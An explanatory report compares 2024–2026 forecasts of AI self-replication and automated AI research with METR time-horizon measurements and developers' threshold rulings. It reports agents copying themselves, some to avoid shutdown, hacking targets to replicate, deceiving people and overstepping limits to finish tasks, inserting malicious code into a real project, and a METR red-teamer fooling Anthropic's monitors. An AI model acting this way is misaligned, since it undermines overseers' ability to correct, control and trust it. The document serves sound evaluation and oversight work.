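# Forecasts that AI would cross autonomy and AI research thresholds, checked against METR's findings and developers' rulings, 2024 to 2026

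## What are the autonomy and AI research thresholds, and who rules on them?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that name the severe dangers the companies watch for and the precautions they will take as their models improve. The best-known dangers are weapons and hacking, but the policies also cover autonomous replication and automated AI research. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself, gets the resources it needs to run, and keeps itself running without human help. In automated AI research, models do so much of the work of building better models that new abilities and risks arrive faster than people can check them.

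From 2024 on, forecasters, scenario writers and AI companies predicted when models would reach these abilities. Those forecasts are hard to grade because the companies rule on whether their own models have crossed the thresholds, and they have reworded the thresholds several times. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, determined on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, the threshold's wording was four months old.

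### Who decides, and in which documents

Capability thresholds are central to a safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, that signals a meaningful rise in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. Most of the twelve developers' policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* have such thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development plans.

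Developers announce their rulings mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a new model and covers that model's abilities, tests and risks. In a risk report, the developer argues how large the risks from all its models are, given their abilities and safeguards. Anthropic published its first risk report under its current type of policy in February 2026 and has committed to publishing a new one every three to six months. Anthropic's risk reports also cover some models that it uses only internally, including any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

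Each company's own management makes the final ruling. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final determination. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, 2026, they then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body. The company needs explicit approval from both only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

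Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments, makes the first judgment on whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The group reviews test results, but OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so scores alone do not decide the ruling. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

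Google DeepMind leaves even more to discretion. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concedes that the company's assessments will often be partly subjective. For AI research, the company may also rely on information about how much it has sped up its own work, since no outsider is likely to put much more effort into machine-learning research than Google does. That reasoning is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot see the best evidence. A critical analysis on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the April 2026 changes but still found too much reliance on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

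The outside organization that comes closest to checking these rulings is METR, a non-profit, formerly called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It also helped invent the system it now checks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about the company's legal duties, credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind, and Anthropic has said much the same. METR sometimes reviews a developer's reasoning as well. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, which it considered weak evidence because of the survey's sample, questions and framing.

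These reviews depend on what the developer shares. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an internal critique of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, and details of the survey. METR had already seen a version of the report with five passages that the public text leaves out. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic wants the public and its employees to take reviewers' opinions seriously, but reviewers such as METR only provide findings and have no vote on the developer's ruling.

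### Anthropic's wording, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold more often than the other two companies, and its changes matter most for the events of late 2026.

In the October 2024 policy, which introduced the threshold, a model could meet it in either of two ways. One was to take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, which the company would judge by how well the model did on "representative tasks". The other was to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic put "dramatic" at roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year, which is about two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate. It estimated that in that period the computing power used for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of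 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold growth a year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35) over two years.

Anthropic set a checkpoint below this threshold: the ability to carry out, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would treat the threshold as ruled out for any model that could not do such tasks. Reaching the checkpoint would not show that a model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic would then begin testing for the threshold directly, publish an update and aim to have tighter security in place.

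In March 2025 Anthropic turned the two routes into separate thresholds, and it kept them separate in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. AI R&D-4 covered automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered a 1,000-fold increase in one year. Despite its number, AI R&D-4 called for the company's level 3 security standard. If a model passed AI R&D-4, Anthropic also had to write an affirmative case, an argument that it had identified the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic made the test vaguer by deleting the phrase about performance on representative tasks, which had been the only indication of how anyone would tell that a model had automated a junior researcher's job.

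On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in its log of policy changes (2026) that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It kept only a threshold for acceleration, which it would consider crossed once it determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. After that change, no Anthropic threshold could be used to check forecasts of an AI able to do a junior researcher's job.

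The new sentence was ambiguous, as readers soon pointed out. A model might double the pace at which AI improves, or it might double what each researcher gets done, and these are different things. On April 2, 2026, in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company chose the pace at which AI improves and set out the two-part test that, with one important revision, is still in force. Since July the test has read as follows in substance. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines either of these:

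- Its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research. This requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, and that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, such that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

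In July, Anthropic revised the baseline for the doubling. The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Suppose growth in computing power stopped, which would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools made up the whole loss. Progress would continue at its old rate, yet under the April wording this would count as a doubling, because the rate would be twice what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that it should not count, and added a comparison with the fastest extended progress, over at least three generations of models, that the company has observed without significant help from AI. A steady or slowing pace can no longer meet the test, even if it is largely due to AI. In the same revision, Anthropic said that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult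 to operationalize".

The test requires a large effect, double the best pace on record, but only modest proof. The word "expect" allows Anthropic to rule before the doubling shows up in any released model, and the cause need only be plausible. The November 2026 determination relied on the word "expect", since it rested in part on models still to come.

Anthropic has also changed what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the older policy as requiring the company to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its plans for the AI research threshold now include ambitious security projects,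 comprehensive logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports open to outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracks the same danger as "AI self-improvement", which has had two levels since April 15, 2025. A model reaches High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Reaching High triggers stricter security controls. OpenAI describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says its larger investments in safety should be well advanced by then.

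OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. The leading indicator is an AI agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. For that step, this would mean about four weeks, and OpenAI would have to sustain the pace for several months. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards for a Critical model.

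Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Its 2025 texts had two for machine-learning research. A model reached the acceleration level if its use had already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The company gave no figure for "substantially". A model reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost. In April 2026 the company combined machine-learning research and misalignment, the danger of models pursuing goals their makers did not intend, into one risk area. It also introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones and mark significant rather than severe risk.

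Because of these differences, the same facts could lead to different rulings. If AI had tripled a company's progress, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical. At Google DeepMind, the ruling would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's High level is lower than anything now in Anthropic's policy, because giving every researcher a good assistant requires far less capability than replacing them all.

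### Researcher uplift and acceleration

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's doubling also refer to different quantities. The High level refers to researcher uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The doubling refers to acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Public discussion often confuses the two, but a company can truthfully report a large uplift and a small acceleration.

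Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. In its example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. These gains multiply, so a year at double the rate would have to deliver an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same thing, since "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

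Researchers' labour is only one input to AI progress. In the example, half of a normal year's progress comes from additional computing power, which more productive researchers do not create. If AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement and changed nothing else, the year's gain would be 27-fold, equal to one and a half normal years of progress.

### Time horizons and capabilities indexes

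None of the thresholds has a test that directly shows whether it has been crossed. Forecasters and evaluators have relied mainly on two substitutes, METR's time horizon and indexes that combine many benchmarks.

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then runs the model on every task several times. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, from nearly always on those that take a person a few minutes to rarely on those that take days. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results, with success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. If *h* is the horizon, *t* the time a task takes a person, and *b* a number for how steeply success falls, the curve is

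success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Under the formula, a hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and a steepness of 1 would have a success rate of 89% on one-hour tasks, 67% on four-hour tasks, 50% on eight-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For example, this model's horizon at 80% success is two hours. Forecasters extrapolate the doubling time, which is the number of months the longest measured horizon takes to double.

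A model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% may take only minutes on tasks that take people eight hours, but it fails about half of them, so one cannot delegate every such task to it. A horizon also does not translate directly into Anthropic's old checkpoint, which covered "a wide range" of tasks lasting two to eight hours but included no success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% might or might not have passed, depending on how reliable Anthropic wanted it to be.

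A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic calculates an internal version, the AECI. A statistical procedure estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best explain all the known scores. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, and the scale can continue after older benchmarks become too easy to tell models apart.

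When the index is plotted against release dates, a steeper slope suggests faster progress. This makes it a natural tool for Anthropic's test, which refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming any index. But the index's units depend on the statistical method. "Double the rate of progress" could reasonably mean either twice the slope on such a scale or the 81-fold gain in Anthropic's own example, and these readings could give different results.

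### How autonomous replication lost its threshold

Anthropic (2023) made autonomous replication one of two triggers for stricter safeguards in the first version of its policy. A model counted as showing early signs of the ability if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks, which Anthropic had developed with ARC Evals. The tasks tested basic abilities a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world if no human stepped in to stop it.

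In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this trigger with the checkpoint of two- to eight-hour software tasks, which it regarded as a possible precursor to both replication and automated research. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it studied the threat, and that it now believed replication abilities at the level first considered did not call for the stricter safeguards. In a comment under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the company had downgraded the threshold without explaining its reasoning. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic did give a reason, but it published no analysis in the policy to support it. Anthropic also removed the checkpoint when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The nearest remaining threshold covers AI systems with enough access and capacity for subterfuge to sabotage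 important work, which a model could meet without copying itself.

OpenAI originally tracked replication as part of a broader category, model autonomy. In April 2025 it split that category. Self-improvement kept full status, with thresholds and required safeguards, while "autonomous replication and adaptation" became a research category, which the company studies without setting a level that would trigger action. OpenAI said it did not yet understand well enough how the harm would come about. Its legal framework includes tiers for loss of control, and one example for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. OpenAI describes those tiers as exploratory, except for self-improvement.

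Google DeepMind's first framework had a separate domain for autonomy, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. A model would reach the threshold in that domain if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind had dropped the domain by the time it published its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that September. The company was instead exploring how to detect models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control.

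| Date | Policy | AI research threshold | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 19, 2023 | Anthropic, v1.0 | None | Trigger for stricter safeguards, at 50% success on listed tasks |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind, v1.0 | Machine-learning research domain | Separate autonomy domain |
| Oct 15, 2024 | Anthropic, v2.0 | Entry-level remote researcher, or about 1,000-fold scaling in a year | Checkpoint: software tasks of 2 to 8 hours |
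| Mar 31, 2025 | Anthropic, v2.1 | The same two, now separate thresholds | Checkpoint kept |
| Apr 15, 2025 | OpenAI, v2 | High and Critical self-improvement | Research category, no threshold |
| Sept 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 | Critical levels for machine-learning research | No separate domain |
| Feb 24, 2026 | Anthropic, v3.0 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | No threshold |
| Apr 2, 2026 | Anthropic, v3.1 | Two-part test: replace all research staff, or double the pace expected without AI | No threshold |
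| Apr 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind, v3.1 | Critical levels kept, area merged with misalignment | No separate domain |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic, v3.4 | Two-part test, with the doubling also measured against the fastest past progress | No threshold |

Since February 2026, none of the three companies has had a threshold specifically for autonomous replication. Forecasts that models would learn to copy and sustain themselves therefore have to be checked against tests of that ability, while forecasts that models would automate AI research can at least be compared with a developer's ruling.

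## Did models become able to copy and sustain themselves when forecasters expected?

Two forecasts from 2024 gave dates for autonomous replication, one from the head of Anthropic and the other from professional forecasters hired by Google DeepMind. By early December 2026, researchers had shown models copying themselves in tests, including by breaking into weakly protected machines. They had not shown a model that earns enough to cover its running costs and keeps running while people try to remove it.

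### What the forecasters predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the first forecast in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Klein asked how soon models might reach the higher danger levels in Anthropic's safety policy, and Amodei answered "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". He had just described the fourth level, which for misuse meant models that could greatly strengthen the military capabilities of states such as North Korea, China or Russia, and for autonomy meant models that were, by various measures, "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild".

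Taken literally, Amodei's forecast would be met by measurements showing that models had nearly reached the ability to copy and sustain themselves. The stricter reading requires a model that could get computing power outside a test, run a copy of itself there, and keep the copy running despite people's efforts to remove it. On either reading, the forecast cannot fail before the end of 2028.

Google DeepMind hired eight superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, to estimate when models would reach set levels of dangerous ability. Their forecasts accompanied a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). One of the abilities was "self-proliferation", which Phuong described in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, as an AI maintaining its own infrastructure. It might set up an email account and a Bitcoin address,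 then acquire enough resources to keep many copies of itself running. In one test, the company checked whether an AI could build a product that people would pay for.

Phuong reported that the forecasters expected models to reach some of the critical levels in 2025 or 2027, but did not say which year applied to which ability. The forecast date for self-proliferation may have been later than both, and Phuong considered it one of the less likely threats.

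It is also unclear how much passing these tests would mean. Phuong called the link between the tests and the real threats "very rough", and said that none of the tests was yet hard enough for a pass to justify drastic action. A model could therefore pass all of them and still be unable to survive in the real world. This uncertainty mattered little in early 2024, because both Gemini 1.0 models the company tested were extremely far from succeeding on the hardest self-proliferation tasks.

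Google DeepMind estimated how far a failing model was from success by how much help it would need. In one method, a person picks the best of several next steps that the model proposes, and the researchers count the bits of information in those choices. Picking one option out of eight supplies at most three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A falling count would show progress before the first success, which could help forecasters anticipate a threshold.

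### Copying in a test

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first claim that models could already copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They connected each model to a program that let it type commands into a computer, and told it to replicate itself on that computer. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither model refused in any trial.

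Three months later the team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They gave 32 systems ten trials each, and 11 systems succeeded at least once. The best two each succeeded in seven trials. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

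The second task was also harder. The copy had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like another machine. The system had to log in, move its files across, install missing software, and start both the model and the program that controls it. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

These experiments showed that fairly weak models could already handle the mechanics of copying. But Pan and colleagues went too far in calling this the crossing of a red line, because they had removed most of the obstacles:

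- They told the systems to replicate.
- They supplied the address and login details of the target.
- The target was on the same physical server, with a processor set aside for the copy.
- The systems already had all the files that made them up.
- Nobody tried to stop them.

The team defined self-replication as copying to a device that the system "has access to", which leaves out the problem of getting access. In the first paper, they acknowledged a more demanding version, in which the AI earns money and buys or rents its own processors, but left it to future work.

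They also reported that systems had copied themselves to avoid being shut down. In the first paper, the researchers had added code that detected a shutdown and ordered the system to replicate, so the result shows what a person could build but is little evidence of what a model would do on its own. The second paper provides stronger evidence. Pan and colleagues described runs in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that a shutdown was coming and copied itself without explicit instructions, though they had designed the scenario to see whether this would happen.

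The Fudan results are also limited as evidence about the strongest models. The team used downloadable models, which started with their own weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up a model. It chose them because a closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, would first have to obtain its weights to make an independent copy of itself. Without them, both the original and the copy would stop if the developer switched off its servers.

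### From a copy to a survivor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested more of the steps involved. Its 2025 set of tests, *RepliBench*, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running out of human control. AISI wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these abilities and tested seven leading models in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible.

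The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the figure was 9 of 20. This standard is lenient because, if the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries slightly more often than not. A model may well get ten tries at finding a cloud provider, but it may get only one at slipping past its developer's security.

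Scores rose quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between the four abilities.

**Getting the weights.** By 2025, models could copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but in AISI's first round of tests they had trouble with more realistic defences. Downloadable models don't need this step because their weights are already public.

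The models did best at getting computing power and money. They navigated cloud providers' websites, chose machines of the right size and handled cryptocurrency. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated version of the identity check required to open an ordinary financial account, though AISI expected better image generators to improve that result substantially.

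An AI could also take computing power without paying for it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that downloadable models could break into test targets and copy themselves there, and that frontier models succeeded substantially more often. This is the strongest demonstration so far because it combines two steps that earlier studies had mostly tested separately. However, the targets were simple, and an AI may soon lose access to a machine if the owner notices the intrusion.

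**Setting up copies.** The Fudan systems set up copies of themselves under easy conditions. AISI's test was harder because the model had to install copies across a network of machines, and AISI checked whether a copy could then do the same. Models struggled with this test in 2025.

The difference in difficulty explains much of an apparent conflict in the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) had three raters judge whether each of 19 studies measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability and would hold outside the laboratory. They had two studies of autonomous replication, the Fudan work and RepliBench, with conflicting results, so they rated the evidence "Speculative". That grade is fair for the studies but out of date as a guide to late 2026, because the review covers only models available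 up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also stress that their grades are not probabilities.

Keeping access to new machines was among the models' weakest areas in the third quarter of 2025. It is also the hardest ability to test, since a realistic test would need determined people to spend weeks or months trying to find and remove the AI.

A model can score well on each step and still be unlikely to complete them all. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would get through all four in one attempt about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Retrying failed steps would raise that figure, and getting caught would lower it. AISI intended RepliBench mainly to rule replication out, since a model that cannot do the parts probably cannot do the whole. But AISI has said that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

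The length of tasks that models can complete gives another rough check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks, and compared this with METR's time horizon for GPT-5 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The gap has since narrowed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating opponents. An AI would need those skills to hide from people, so the longer software tasks probably overstate how close models are to surviving on their own.

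### Agents running without permission

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, comes closest to answering whether an AI could withstand a shutdown. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It assessed whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

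METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these limits apply to the models of early 2026 and may not hold for those released since.

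A rogue deployment is in some ways easier than autonomous replication. Agents already inside an AI company can run on processors that someone else pays for, so they don't need to earn money or find other computers. But they also face a well-informed opponent, the company, which owns the machines. An agent that cannot withstand its own developer might still last longer on badly run computers elsewhere, and METR's conclusions do not establish whether it would.

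To test Anthropic's monitoring software, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes too. The most advanced models still wrote out their reasoning on hard problems, where monitors could read it, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to do the same. That protection will weaken if models stop needing to reason in writing.

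Agents also went beyond their instructions in 2026, and some of these incidents look like the beginning of an escape. In August, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on AISI's review of 122 runs of its hacking tests across seven models. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately made the tests permissive, giving the models internet access and turning off the filters against misuse. METR has also gathered incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests, and it counts breaking out of a test environment as a form of overreach.

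These incidents do not count as a crossing, because replication also requires an agent to set up a working copy of itself elsewhere that lasts. Tampering with an outside project is a serious breach, but it is not replication. The apparent motive also differs, since an agent that breaks out to get a better score has little reason to keep itself running afterwards. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

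By mid-2026, the incidents had made it hard to argue that models would stay within bounds unless someone told them otherwise, at least for agents with a difficult task and an open internet connection. Up to late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and one could still make that argument.

### How the forecasts turned out

On the literal reading, Amodei's forecast has arguably come true within the forecast period. By summer 2025 the best models passed most of AISI's simplified tasks, and by May 2026 models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there. "Pretty close" reasonably describes these results, although the results on models sustaining themselves leave room to disagree. On the stricter reading, the forecast has not come true, but given the pace of improvement, it still could in the two years left.

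The superforecasters' dates are harder to grade. If they meant that models would self-proliferate in 2025, they were too early by any demanding standard, since models that year still struggled to set up lasting copies and failed identity checks. If they meant 2027, the forecast can't be judged yet. Google DeepMind is unlikely to settle the question with a ruling, because it dropped its separate autonomy threshold in 2025.

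State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a newer forecast with a clearer test. It predicts that within a year an agent in real use will copy itself outside its own environment and keep working after the original is switched off. By the annual review's own grading, 33 of its 69 earlier predictions came true in full and another 13 in part, which suggests roughly even odds for a typical prediction.

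The new prediction requires a real deployment and a copy that outlives the original, so none of the Fudan or AISI tests could fulfill it. But it sets no minimum survival time and does not require the agent to pay for its own computing power. It also does not define what counts as a copy. An agent could install only its controlling program on another machine and keep calling the same model on the developer's servers. That copy might outlive the original and fulfill the prediction, but the developer could end it by cutting off access.

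## How well did extrapolated task lengths predict what METR measured?

Forecasters of automated AI research have relied heavily on METR's time horizon because they can extend its trend to any future date. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. Extending the long-run trend from March 2025 gives about 7 hours for November 2026. Extending a faster trend that METR had already noticed gives about 32 hours. The faster trend was much closer, but the comparison is rough because METR switched to harder tasks during this period.

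### How the extrapolation works

A forecaster needs only a starting horizon and a doubling time. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

horizon = *H* × 2^(*t* / *d*)

Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months (about 2.9 doublings), and to 32 hours if it doubled every four months (five doublings). The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. If the horizon was 50 minutes in March 2025 instead of an hour, the four-month trend still gives just under 27 hours.

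Both doubling times come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure. METR tested 13 models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, took people about a second, and the longest took around 30 hours. To time the tasks, skilled people made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the day, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but in 2024 they seemed to double about every four months.

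Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That range now looks late. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 more doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027, and even at seven months per doubling it would do so in mid-2028. The forecast could still come true, but only if progress became slower than the trend it was based on.

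### What METR measured

The table compares METR's estimates with the two trends, both starting from one hour in March 2025. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Release | Model | 7-month trend | 4-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 17 min (1 h 5 min to 4 h 25 min) |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 10 min | 4 h | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
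| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h 10 min | 4 h | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 h | 6 h 40 min | About 14.5 h (6 h to 98 h), later corrected to about 12 h |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 40 min | 9 h 30 min | At least 16 h |
| Nov 2026 | Best public models | 7 h | 32 h | Up to 27 h, on harder tasks |

Until the end of 2025, no single measurement could show whether the four-month or the seven-month trend was right. METR placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between the two and within the margin of error of both. Claude Opus 4.5 followed a few days later. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR paper's co-authors, rounded its horizon to 4 hours and 50 minutes. That was above the four-month trend, but the interval given in *The Autonomous Frontier* ran from under two hours to more than twenty, which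 included both trends. But for Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval was twice what the seven-month trend gave for February 2026.

These intervals also make comparisons between models look less certain than they are. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to include, which affects all models similarly. If the tasks are too easy, every estimated horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next may still be about right.

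METR had to revise its measurements as models improved. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 METR introduced a larger set with more long tasks (winter progress report, METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). By May even the larger set was too easy, and when METR added Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

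On November 20, 2026, METR published results on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

These numbers don't fit well with the earlier ones. A rise from 16 hours in April to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of more than nine months, a sharp slowdown. Had the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached 47 hours by November. The change of tasks is the most likely explanation, since the same model can have a shorter horizon on a harder set. The earlier figures may also have been too high, because the earlier set had few tasks that the best models could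 not do.

Epoch AI's findings give the faster trend some outside support. Epoch found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, starting around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautioned that the acceleration may be smaller on work that is hard to check, a limitation that also applies to METR's trend.

### METR's own forecast for OpenAI

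METR used the same method to judge how dangerous upcoming models might be. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it asked whether OpenAI could build a seriously dangerous model within six months. The two dangers it considered were AI that makes researchers more than ten times faster and AI that replicates autonomously.

To estimate an upper limit, METR repeatedly resampled its data. Each sample gave a slightly different growth rate and a slightly different horizon for the new model. METR then projected each result forward, assuming that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of these projections, was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other reasonable methods might give a longer horizon, METR set its upper bound at 20 hours, and judged that even this would be too short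 for either danger.

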